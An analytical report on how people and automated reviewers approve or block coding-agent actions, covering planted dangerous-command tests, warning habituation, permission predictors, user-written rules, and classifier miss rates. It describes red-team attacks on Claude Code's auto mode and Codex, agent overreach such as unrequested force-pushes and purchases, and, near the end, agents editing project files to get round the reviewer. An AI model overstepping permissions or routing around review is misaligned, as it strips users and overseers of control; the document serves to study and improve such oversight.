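Approval rates in usage logs don't show whether people would refuse a dangerous request. An evaluator can test this by inserting a request that the user ought to refuse into an ordinary session and recording the user's response.

### How to plant a request

Suppose a company wants to test programmers who use an agent to fix bugs. A planted-request test could go like this:

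1. Choose a command that any competent programmer would refuse once they understood it, such as one that uploads the project's passwords to an unknown website. Check this with a few programmers who have plenty of time to read it.
2. Give participants ordinary tasks without telling them that the study is about permissions.
3. Decide at random how many prompts each participant will answer before the dangerous one, for example 5, 20 or 50.
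4. At that point, replace the text of the next prompt with the dangerous command. The harness must never run it, whatever the participant clicks.
5. Show other participants an unusual but harmless command instead, to find out how often people refuse things they should allow.
6. Record each answer and how long the prompt stayed on the screen.
7. Immediately afterwards, ask participants what the command would have done and why they answered as they did. Then explain the deception.

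The answers to the questions at step 7 show why a grant was uninformed. Someone who can't remember the command probably didn't notice it, and fewer prompts might help. Someone who thought the command made a backup needs a clearer prompt. Someone who understood the command but assumed that nothing in a test could do harm decided reasonably, so the evaluator needs a more realistic test. Refusals need the same check, because a participant may refuse a dangerous command only because it looks slow.

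The questions also reveal what the study is about, so each participant gives only one answer without suspecting its purpose. The test therefore needs many participants. An evaluator needs about 100 in each group, for example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 17% to 5%.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it never ran anything dangerous.

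The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
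| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Blocking a command whenever either the person or the classifier objected would have caught 943 commands (89.6%). That is only six more than the classifier would have caught alone, and a person would have had to answer every prompt.

The testers did worst on the commands the classifier wrongly allowed, where it most needed their help. They blocked 5% of these, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Perhaps the same commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, so this pattern could come from one or two of them.

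The table also points to a risk in letting users overrule the classifier. If a harness asked users to confirm each block, and they answered as these testers did, 800 of the 937 blocked commands would still run. Users might read more carefully if the prompt said that a reviewer had flagged the command, but Anthropic didn't test this.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, some of the drop may reflect which testers reached the later prompts, because people who click quickly get there sooner. Fatigue can't explain most of the approvals, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early. If everyone had done as well as the early group, testers would have blocked about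 17% of dangerous commands overall instead of 13.6%.

### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers had no project of their own to lose. Some may have understood the command and approved it because they correctly assumed that the environment was safe.

Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that test conditions greatly affect whether people heed a warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a laboratory study in which 57 people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% ignored it, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to ignore a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

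People may therefore block far more than 13.6% of dangerous commands on their own projects. But they would have to block more than six times as many to match the classifier, so its lead on clearly dangerous commands is probably real, even if the test overstates it. The result could differ for subtler commands. The person may be the only one who knows that a database holds the sole copy of last year's orders, but they can't use such knowledge in a test built on obviously dangerous commands.

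Anthropic's result also covers only one kind of error, approving a harmful command. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* measured both kinds of error and found that people asked about every action blocked 59.6% of overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. That blocking rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, partly because seven of the 18 actions were overreach, which gave participants frequent reasons to refuse.

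Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment can't show whether this is good advice, because none of its participants had anything at stake.

### Why repetition weakens attention

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly. In the first, the researchers scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people who looked at computer security warnings on five consecutive days. Participants' eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points of an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Their attention recovered only partly overnight.

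The second experiment tested how people responded to risky permission requests on their own phones. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. A permission list appeared before each installation, and about a third of the lists included one of four invented permissions, such as "Delete your photos". The researchers had told the students never to install an app with any of these, and they had to pass a quiz on the rule before starting.

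At the start, participants refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused 55%. A randomly chosen group, who saw the color, symbols or animation change from one list to the next, still refused 76%.

The students knew the rule, and each category offered ten apps, so neither ignorance nor a lack of alternatives explains the decline. They may have learned that breaking the rule had no consequences, but this applied equally to both groups, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence that part of the decline came from lost attention. Each student saw about 71 lists over the three weeks, and someone who approves every action of a coding agent can see that many prompts in a day.

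*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every prompt from an agent, even one for a routine action, uses up part of a "finite pool of attention".

 

A hypothetical example using the block rates of Anthropic's testers shows how more prompts can reduce safety. Suppose an agent attempts ten dangerous actions. If the harness asks for approval of every action, the user sees all ten among hundreds of prompts and, at a 5% block rate, stops 0.5 of them on average. If the harness asks rarely, the user sees only four of the ten but, at a 17% block rate, stops 0.68 on average.

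### Whether people notice their own lapses

People who miss a problem often feel sure that they haven't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that code could pass these checks and still be wrong.

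Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful. Sixteen people caught one defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught the defect. Evaluators who rely on questionnaires should therefore ask people what they did and compare each person's answers with their usual ones.

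In two other tasks, the checks failed visibly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more attentive only briefly. The evidence is weak, because the 11 tasks came from six people and one more catch would have doubled the rate.

Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Either feedback or practice may have helped, but the study can't separate their effects because every participant received feedback. Participants were also reviewing finished code, which allows more time than a prompt that pauses the agent.

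### Browser warnings that people heeded

Some warnings still work despite habituation. Akhawe and Felt studied responses to 25.4 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers in 2013. People ignored only 7% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites. When the browser warned that it couldn't verify a website's identity, people ignored 33% of the warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

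Warnings about malicious sites were almost always right, while identity warnings often came from a harmless mistake by the website's owner. That may be why people took identity warnings less seriously, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two browsers.

Some of that difference comes from how often each browser repeated a warning. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. The same behavior counts as ignoring 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Approval rates for agents are similarly hard to compare when one harness saves users' answers and another doesn't.

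Repetition may explain some of the rest. The most common identity problem in Chrome caused 56% of its identity warnings, and people ignored those warnings 82% of the time. Expired certificates caused 18%, and people ignored those warnings only 57% of the time and took longer to decide. People may also have thought one problem was more dangerous than the other, so this isn't proof of fatigue.

People can heed a warning without understanding it. They opened the explanation in only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. Google later redesigned that warning to steer people toward the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%. Steering works well when one answer is nearly always right. But most of an agent's prompts are for harmless commands, so a design that steered people toward refusing them would block a lot of useful work.

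### What practitioners say they consider

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines how software practitioners decide what to let agents do. The researchers interviewed 18 people who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, and 81% if the request had clear limits. But 62% said they would never let an agent see sensitive data. These preferences conflict when a read-only request covers a folder that contains passwords, so a prompt needs to show what the agent could read.

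Practitioners also asked whether the action fitted the task and whether they could undo it. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't match what they had asked for, and 69% were less likely to approve deleting files. One interviewee relied on backups and Git, which records earlier versions of a project, to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether the user can reverse an action, since deleting a file that is easy to restore is much less serious than deleting the only copy.

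Trust made people more willing to approve requests, and 57% cited their experience with a tool or its maker's reputation. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, said they would read nothing and ship the result if it worked.

Isolation had a similar effect, as 82% were more willing to approve in a controlled environment. This is another reason to doubt that Anthropic's testers behaved as they would on their own projects.

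The survey is better evidence of what people consider relevant than of what they do. Seventy percent said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read requests carefully, and 21% said they approved by default. Like the phone users who claimed to have turned down apps, these participants may have made themselves sound more careful than they are. People with strong opinions about permissions may also have been more likely to volunteer.

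The interviews also show that a refusal can be as poorly informed as an approval. One person refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on, and the person couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. Someone who denies access to a password file may want the agent to try another file or not to log in at all, and a "deny" button doesn't distinguish the two.

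### Conditions that make an informed grant more likely

People can make an informed grant only if the prompt shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, approving `python3 setup.py` allows whatever that script contains, which the user can't learn by reading the prompt more carefully. These were reports of problems, so they don't show how common such prompts are.

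The harness could list the files a command would change and show whether the user can restore them. This information belongs in the prompt, since few people open a separate explanation. The harness or the operating system should generate it where possible, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring description of a harmful command.

Prompts should also be rare enough that people still read them. The phone experiment and the falling rate among Anthropic's testers both support this, but the testers' rate was already low early in the session, so showing fewer prompts won't be enough. Varying a prompt's appearance slowed habituation on phones and would be easy to try.

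Reviewers need enough knowledge and time. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with agents made no clear difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair, so a compulsory delay before approval wouldn't necessarily produce the same benefit.

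Finally, people should be able to refuse without much inconvenience. The students could pick another app and the browser users could visit another website, but someone who refuses an agent's request may have to do the work themselves. Refusing would be easier if the agent offered a safer alternative alongside its request.

None of these studies varied all of these conditions for an agent's prompts. A company could vary them by randomly giving some users a prompt that shows only the command and others a prompt that also states what the command will do, then planting dangerous and harmless requests in both groups. If the longer prompt makes people refuse more of both kinds of request, it has made them more cautious without making them better informed.

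## Replacing repeated questions with predicted decisions and standing rules

People read permission prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. A harness can show fewer prompts by predicting what the user would answer or by applying standing rules the user has set. The number of remaining prompts is a poor test of either method, because software that allows every action shows none.

### Predicting a phone user's next answer

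Ask-on-first-use already predicts that the user would give the same answer every time. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* measures how often this prediction is wrong and tests whether software can predict more accurately by considering the circumstances of each request.

The researchers followed 131 Android users for an average of 32 days in early 2016. About once a day, the phone described something an app had just accessed and asked whether the person would have allowed it. Participants knew their answers wouldn't affect the app. They wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 requests.

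To simulate ask-on-first-use, the researchers took each person's first answer about an app and a permission, and counted how often later answers about the same pair differed. They also trained a model to predict the answers. Its inputs included the permission, whether the app was visible, and how often the person had refused similar requests, including requests made while the same app was on the screen. The model started with the answers of the other 130 participants, then learned from up to 12 answers from the new user, about as many as ask-on-first-use would have needed.

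| Median error rate | Ask-on-first-use | Predictor after 12 answers |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| All participants | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| People who allowed or denied nearly everything (53%) | 6.7% | Close to 0% |
| People whose answers varied (47%) | 35.5% | About 20% |

The 3.2% is for the median participant, and just over half of the participants were easy to predict because they gave almost the same answer to everything. For people whose answers depended on the situation, the predictor was still wrong about one time in five. When it had no answers from a new user in this group, it did barely better than guessing.

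Even a small error rate produces many wrong decisions, because apps on these phones made a sensitive request roughly every six seconds. If the overall error rates held for all those requests, ask-on-first-use would make about 2,200 wrong decisions a day and the predictor about 460.

Asking more questions doesn't help with every user. For ten participants, the predictor was unsure about some decisions even after 12 answers, and its median accuracy for these people was 60%. The researchers suggest asking such users less and accepting more errors, since they may be answering at random or for reasons the model can't observe.

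The bigger doubt is whether participants would give the same answers if those answers took effect. Refusing had no consequences for participants, which may be why they wanted to deny 60% of requests, while people deny about one in six real prompts. The researchers expect that many of those who refused everything would become more selective if refusals disabled features they wanted, which would make their decisions harder to predict. *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* describes a later system built into Android.

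### Recommending settings instead of deciding

A typical phone user has well over a hundred permission settings to decide on, according to Spice (2016), in *It’s Automatic*. Liu, Andersen and colleagues, in *Follow My Recommendations* (2016), tested an assistant that recommends settings and leaves the decision to the user. An earlier draft of the paper, *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (2016), explains how it works:

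1. The researchers collected the permission settings of 84 people and sorted them into seven profiles.
2. A new user answers up to five yes-or-no questions about the apps on their own phone.
3. The assistant matches the user to a profile and lists permissions it recommends denying.
4. The user accepts all, some or none of the list.

In the published trial with 72 people, users adopted 78.7% of the recommendations. The assistant then sent daily reminders of what apps were accessing, and users changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted.

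The 78.7% adoption rate can't be compared with the error rates for ask-on-first-use, and the trial did not test the two approaches against each other. The assistant recommended only denials, so the adoption rate leaves out the denials it should have recommended but didn't. In the draft's smaller trial, users accepted 123 recommendations and on the same day denied 85 other permissions that the assistant had not listed. By that measure, the assistant found 59% of the permissions they wanted to deny.

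People may also accept a recommendation because it is convenient. Five of the seven people who accepted every recommendation in the draft's trial said they trusted the assistant. An evaluator could separate agreement from trust by adding a few recommendations that contradict the user's profile and counting how many the user accepts.

### Predicting what an agent may share

Software that predicts phone permission decisions deals with a short list of permissions, but an agent may ask for almost any kind of personal data. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether software could predict what data people would let an agent share.

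Researchers asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as retrieving last year's tax filing. For each item of data, they could always share it, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

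Participants often approved these planted requests. In a separate step, they had picked the data they thought a task required. They agreed to share an unnecessary item 38% of the time when they had correctly judged it unnecessary, and 78% of the time when they had wrongly thought the task needed it. Wu and colleagues began the survey with privacy questions and warned in every permission question that the agent might ask for too much, so people may share even more in ordinary use.

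The predictor was a language model given a description of the person, their earlier answers, and some predictions based on people who had answered similarly. Its predictions matched the person's own answers 85.1% of the time. The predictions it was most confident about matched 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of the decisions. A harness that relied only on these confident predictions would settle 26 of every 100 decisions, get one or two of those wrong, and still leave 74 to the user. The predictor would have been right on about 82% of those 74.

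Even 26 in 100 is too high, because the researchers tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, people chose "always" for 34% of requests and "never" for 11%, and wanted the assistant to ask again for the rest. If the harness does ask again in those cases, confident predictions would settle only about 12 of every 100 requests.

### What an accuracy figure hides

A predictor makes a miss when it grants something the user would refuse, and a false block when it refuses something the user would grant. Accuracy counts both errors equally. It also depends on how many requests people want to allow, which in this test was 5,244 of 7,563. Software that allowed everything would therefore have been right 69% of the time:

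| Method | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-block rate |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Allow everything | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Predictor without the person's earlier answers | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| Predictor with all the available earlier answers | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Without access to earlier answers, the predictor stops more than two-thirds of unwanted sharing, but it scores slightly lower on accuracy than using no protection.

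When the predictor had earlier answers, its two error rates were almost the same. But it wrongly refused about 780 requests and wrongly granted about 350, because people wanted to allow more than twice as many requests as they wanted to refuse. If each wrongful grant does ten times as much damage as a wrongful refusal, the 350 wrongful grants account for more than four-fifths of the total damage.

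On a phone, wrongly refusing a request is usually safer than wrongly granting it, since the user can grant access later but can't take back data that an app has already received. A wrong refusal does more harm when an agent is working unattended, because it may end the task. The harness can require more confidence to grant a request than to refuse one, and the right thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of error does.

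Averages also hide weaknesses. The predictor refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that people wanted to allow, so an agent using it would struggle to buy anything. That figure probably rests on few answers, but there is better support for the differences between users. Average accuracy was 98% for the fifth of users it predicted best and 70% for the fifth it predicted worst.

The test also can't show whether the predictor would stop an agent that asks for too much. Wu and colleagues appear to have left the planted requests out of it. Even if they had included them, a predictor could score 100% while approving excessive requests, because it learns from people's answers and is scored against them, and people often agreed to share data the task didn't need.

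A fair evaluation would collect repeated answers from the same people, including answers to planted requests. It would then apply ask-on-first-use and the predictor to each person's later requests, and report each method's miss rate, false-block rate and number of questions.

### Rules that people write before the agent starts

Standing rules avoid this guesswork. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tests whether people who don't work in software can protect themselves by writing such rules.

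The 113 participants supervised an agent through the same simulated day, in which it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants used one of three designs:

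- Thirty-four people approved or denied every action.
- Forty-four people used automated review. A model had already decided to allow eight of the necessary actions and to refer the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- Thirty-five people wrote rules. They chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

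| | Approve each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules saw far fewer prompts than people who approved each action, but their rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower after adjustment for the action and its order (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their rate was also 14.5 points lower than that of people with automated review, though that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs.

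The 13-second saving over approving each action could be due to chance. It also counts all the time spent writing rules against a single day. Judging from the totals, writing the rules took about 31 seconds and answering prompts took 98. If people reused the same rules on another, similar day, they would spend 98 seconds that day, compared with 142 for someone approving each action.

Participants reported about the same sense of control in all three groups, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in protection.

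#### Why the rules settled so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for ten. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision. Across the 35 people, the agent attempted 245 acts of overreach, with these results:

| Rule that applied | Ran | Blocked |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Ask | 133 | 66 |
| Do it automatically | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 31 |

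Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that ran. Yan concludes that people may know they want to decide case by case but be unwilling or unable to commit to a broad rule.

Their reluctance was reasonable, given the categories. Applying some simple sets of rules to the 18 actions shows how little choice they had:

| Rules | Prompts | Overreach blocked in advance | Overreach allowed in advance | Necessary actions blocked |
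| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| "Ask" for everything | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Never" for private information, "ask" for the rest | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Never" for everything | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| "Do it automatically" for everything | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Private information was the only category in which every action the agent requested was overreach. If all 35 people had chosen "never" for that category and answered the other prompts as they did, they would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%. Only ten people chose "never". The others could not know that the agent would have no good reason to read private data that day.

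More specific rules might help, and Yan suggests basing them on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data. A spending limit would not have worked here, because any limit high enough for the ride would also have allowed the cheaper lounge pass and $12 travel insurance. The user would need a rule about purpose, such as buying only what they had asked for, and the harness would need some way to judge whether a purchase fits.

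A company can run the same test on its own logs. It would label past actions as necessary or not, apply a proposed set of rules, and count the prompts, the overreach allowed and the necessary actions blocked. It should also test the rules on actions taken after the user wrote them, because rules that fit the actions a user has already seen may not work on new ones.

#### Why people approved more overreach

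People in the rules group approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who approved each action and 46% with automated review. The rules group's frequent choice of "ask" doesn't explain why it did worse than people who approved each action, because someone who chose "ask" for everything would see the same seven requests for overreach and could refuse the same ones.

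Part of this gap comes from which prompts people saw. People most opposed to an action could choose "never", and their later refusals were then left out of the approval rate. However, counting every automatic block as a refusal and every automatic action as an approval still gives the rules group a rate of 60%, well above 40%.

People who wrote rules may have felt protected and looked less carefully, or they may have taken a prompt as a sign that the system was working. The experiment can't test these explanations because the designs differed in several ways. An evaluator could isolate the effect of writing rules by showing two groups identical prompts and telling only one group that the prompts follow from its own rules.

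### Later recruitment and a fixed script

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. Of the 35 people in that group, 19 were recruited later and could not have been assigned to another design, so any difference between early and late recruits could affect the comparison.

The difference between the groups is larger without the later recruits. In the original sample, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). The later recruits therefore didn't create the difference, but this check includes only 16 people in the rules group.

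The original sample had 34, 44 and 16 people in the three groups, which makes the rules group, with 16, suspiciously small. If each person had an equal chance of being assigned each design, a particular group would be that small less than once in 1,000 trials. Either the chances were unequal, or more people dropped out of the rules group, which had an extra step to complete. If the people who left differed from those who stayed, even the original groups were not fully comparable.

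Giving everyone the same scripted actions made the comparison fair, but it limits how far the results apply. Overreach was far more common than most users would tolerate from a real agent. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, and one short day can't show whether people would improve their rules after a bad experience.

The rules also worked perfectly in the script because Yan had assigned every action to a category by hand. A real harness would have to classify each tool itself. In a separate test, a language model used descriptions to classify 120 tools, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. A simulated "never" rule then failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it shouldn't have, and a user who chose "never" would probably not expect either kind of error. Asking the user about uncertain cases lowered the 14% to 11% but raised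 unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

### What a task requires and what a user will accept

Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's task didn't require it, whether or not the participant liked the idea. Calling the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach, but 88% of the people who decided on each action separately allowed it, as did everyone in the rules group who received the prompt. Only 21% of those deciding on each action allowed a public post about their travels. It seems harsh to count approving the call as the same failure of protection as approving the post.

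Without the airport call, the main result still holds: people who approved each action blocked 68% of overreach, and the rules group blocked about 45%.

Some approvals also conflicted with the answers participants gave before the simulation to questions about similar actions. People in the rules group received prompts for 56 acts of overreach that they had said the agent should never do, and approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or approved without much thought.

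The opposite conflict occurs when a task requires something the user won't allow. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, people withheld their Social Security number in 46% of cases where the task needed it, and passport information in 54%. Some may prefer to finish the task themselves.

Evaluators should label each action twice, for whether the task required it and for whether the user wanted it after understanding its effect. Blocking an optional phone call that the user would have welcomed does little harm compared with allowing an unwanted public post. If the agent can't finish because the user refused to share a passport, the evaluator should record a lost task but not a false block.

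## Measuring the errors of a model that approves actions

Like a permission predictor, an automated reviewer can allow an action it should block or block one it should allow. Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode, meaning the share of harmful actions it allowed, range from about 6% to 81%, mostly because the tests used different actions and defined harm differently.

### How to score a reviewer

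A basic test has four steps:

1. Collect actions that an agent proposed, either in real sessions or in tasks built to provoke mistakes.
2. Label each action as one the reviewer should allow or should block, without looking at what the reviewer decided.
3. Decide which actions count. An evaluator can include everything the agent did, or only what the harness sent to the reviewer.
4. Run the reviewer, then compute its miss rate from the harmful actions and its false-block rate from the acceptable ones.

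Real sessions supply plenty of acceptable actions but very few harmful ones, which is why companies often write the harmful ones themselves.

Labeling is the hardest step. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists several questions that evaluators have to settle when labeling, such as when a reviewer should step in and what counts as the user's authorization. If an agent writes a script that deletes a database and runs it ten minutes later, the evaluator has to decide whether the reviewer should have blocked the agent from writing the script or only from running it.

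A reviewer's measured miss rate can depend heavily on which harmful actions the test includes. In a test by Trębacz and colleagues, Codex's reviewer missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, leaking secrets or uploading data. It missed 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The reviewer allowed most of the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block. The researchers often agreed with it, so some of these misses are disagreements about the labels.

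A reviewer's denial rate also depends on which actions are counted. Including actions the reviewer never had a chance to block lowers the rate and makes it look less obstructive. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven requests, which was about 1% of the 720 it received but 0.07% of all the agent's actions.

### What the reviewers check, and what follows a block

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick check that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a second check reasons before deciding. The classifier has more than 20 default rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or credentials, and skipping review of shared systems. It also considers whether the user authorized the action. Since 2026, some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service,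 have stayed blocked even if the user asked for them.

According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer has a similar list: sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, broadly weakening security, and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. The reviewer can look things up before deciding but rarely does.

When Claude Code or Codex blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

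### The error rates the companies report

In March 2026 Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The first was ordinary tool calls by its own staff. The second was risky actions that Claude had really attempted without the user having asked for them. The third was invented attempts to send private data out:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :-- | :-- | --: | --: |
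| 10,000 real tool calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real unrequested risky actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage has flagged, so it can release an action but never add a block. Adding it therefore reduces false blocks but increases misses. A company that cared much more about harm than about delay could use only the first stage, but it would then have about 850 false blocks per 10,000 ordinary calls instead of about 40.

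In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history with a force-push.

The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate for similar actions could be between 9% and 30%. The figure may also be optimistic, because Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage and choose the classifier's inputs. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

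Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. Anthropic tested its classifier on real cases, so this result doesn't mean that Codex's reviewer is better.

Neither result describes the current products well. Anthropic's March figures are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic has also given the classifier more information, such as whether a project has unsaved changes that a command would discard.

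### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks it had withheld. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

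The attacks that Apollo withheld are better evidence because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them. On these, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the original miss rate on this set was also 12%, the classifier would have missed 120 of 1,000 attacks before the improvement. It would now miss about 60 of those and about 18 that it used to catch, for a miss rate of about 7.8%.

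Anthropic doesn't say whether false blocks rose or fell, so part of the improvement may come from blocking more actions overall. Anthropic attributes the improvement mainly to giving the classifier more context, which could reduce both kinds of error. It also warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, since Claude would not attempt such malicious actions unprompted.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from a company called Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each:

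| Model and product | Checks off | Automated review on |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Finding no successful attacks against auto mode is weak evidence that it works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. For Codex, successful attacks fell by about two-thirds with its sandbox and reviewer in place. The attackers had optimized their text against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results. In August, the software developer Willison (2026) reported that a later outside test had found successful attacks on auto mode.

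### AmPermBench

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks where the agent could easily act on the wrong thing. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Each project contains items the user wants changed and very similar items the agent must leave alone. A request might be "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", where `job-dev-4812-a` is the right target and `job-dev-4812-s` is a wrong one.

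Fixed rules determined the right targets for each request. Claude Opus then labeled every action that changed something, and the harness's log showed whether auto mode had allowed it:

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Should be blocked | 115 | 27 | 142 |
| Should be allowed | 89 | 22 | 111 |
| Total | 204 | 49 | 253 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, a miss rate of 81.0%. It blocked 22 of the 111 actions it should have allowed, a false-block rate of 19.8%. Overall, it made the right decision on 46% of the actions, while software that allowed everything would have been right on 44%.

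#### Actions that never reach the reviewer

Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without review, on the grounds that the user can inspect and undo such edits later. In AmPermBench, files in the project also recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the file instead. Separating these edits from the actions that the classifier did review gives very different rates:

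| Actions | Missed | Falsely blocked |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Reviewed by the classifier (160) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped review (93) | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All (253) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

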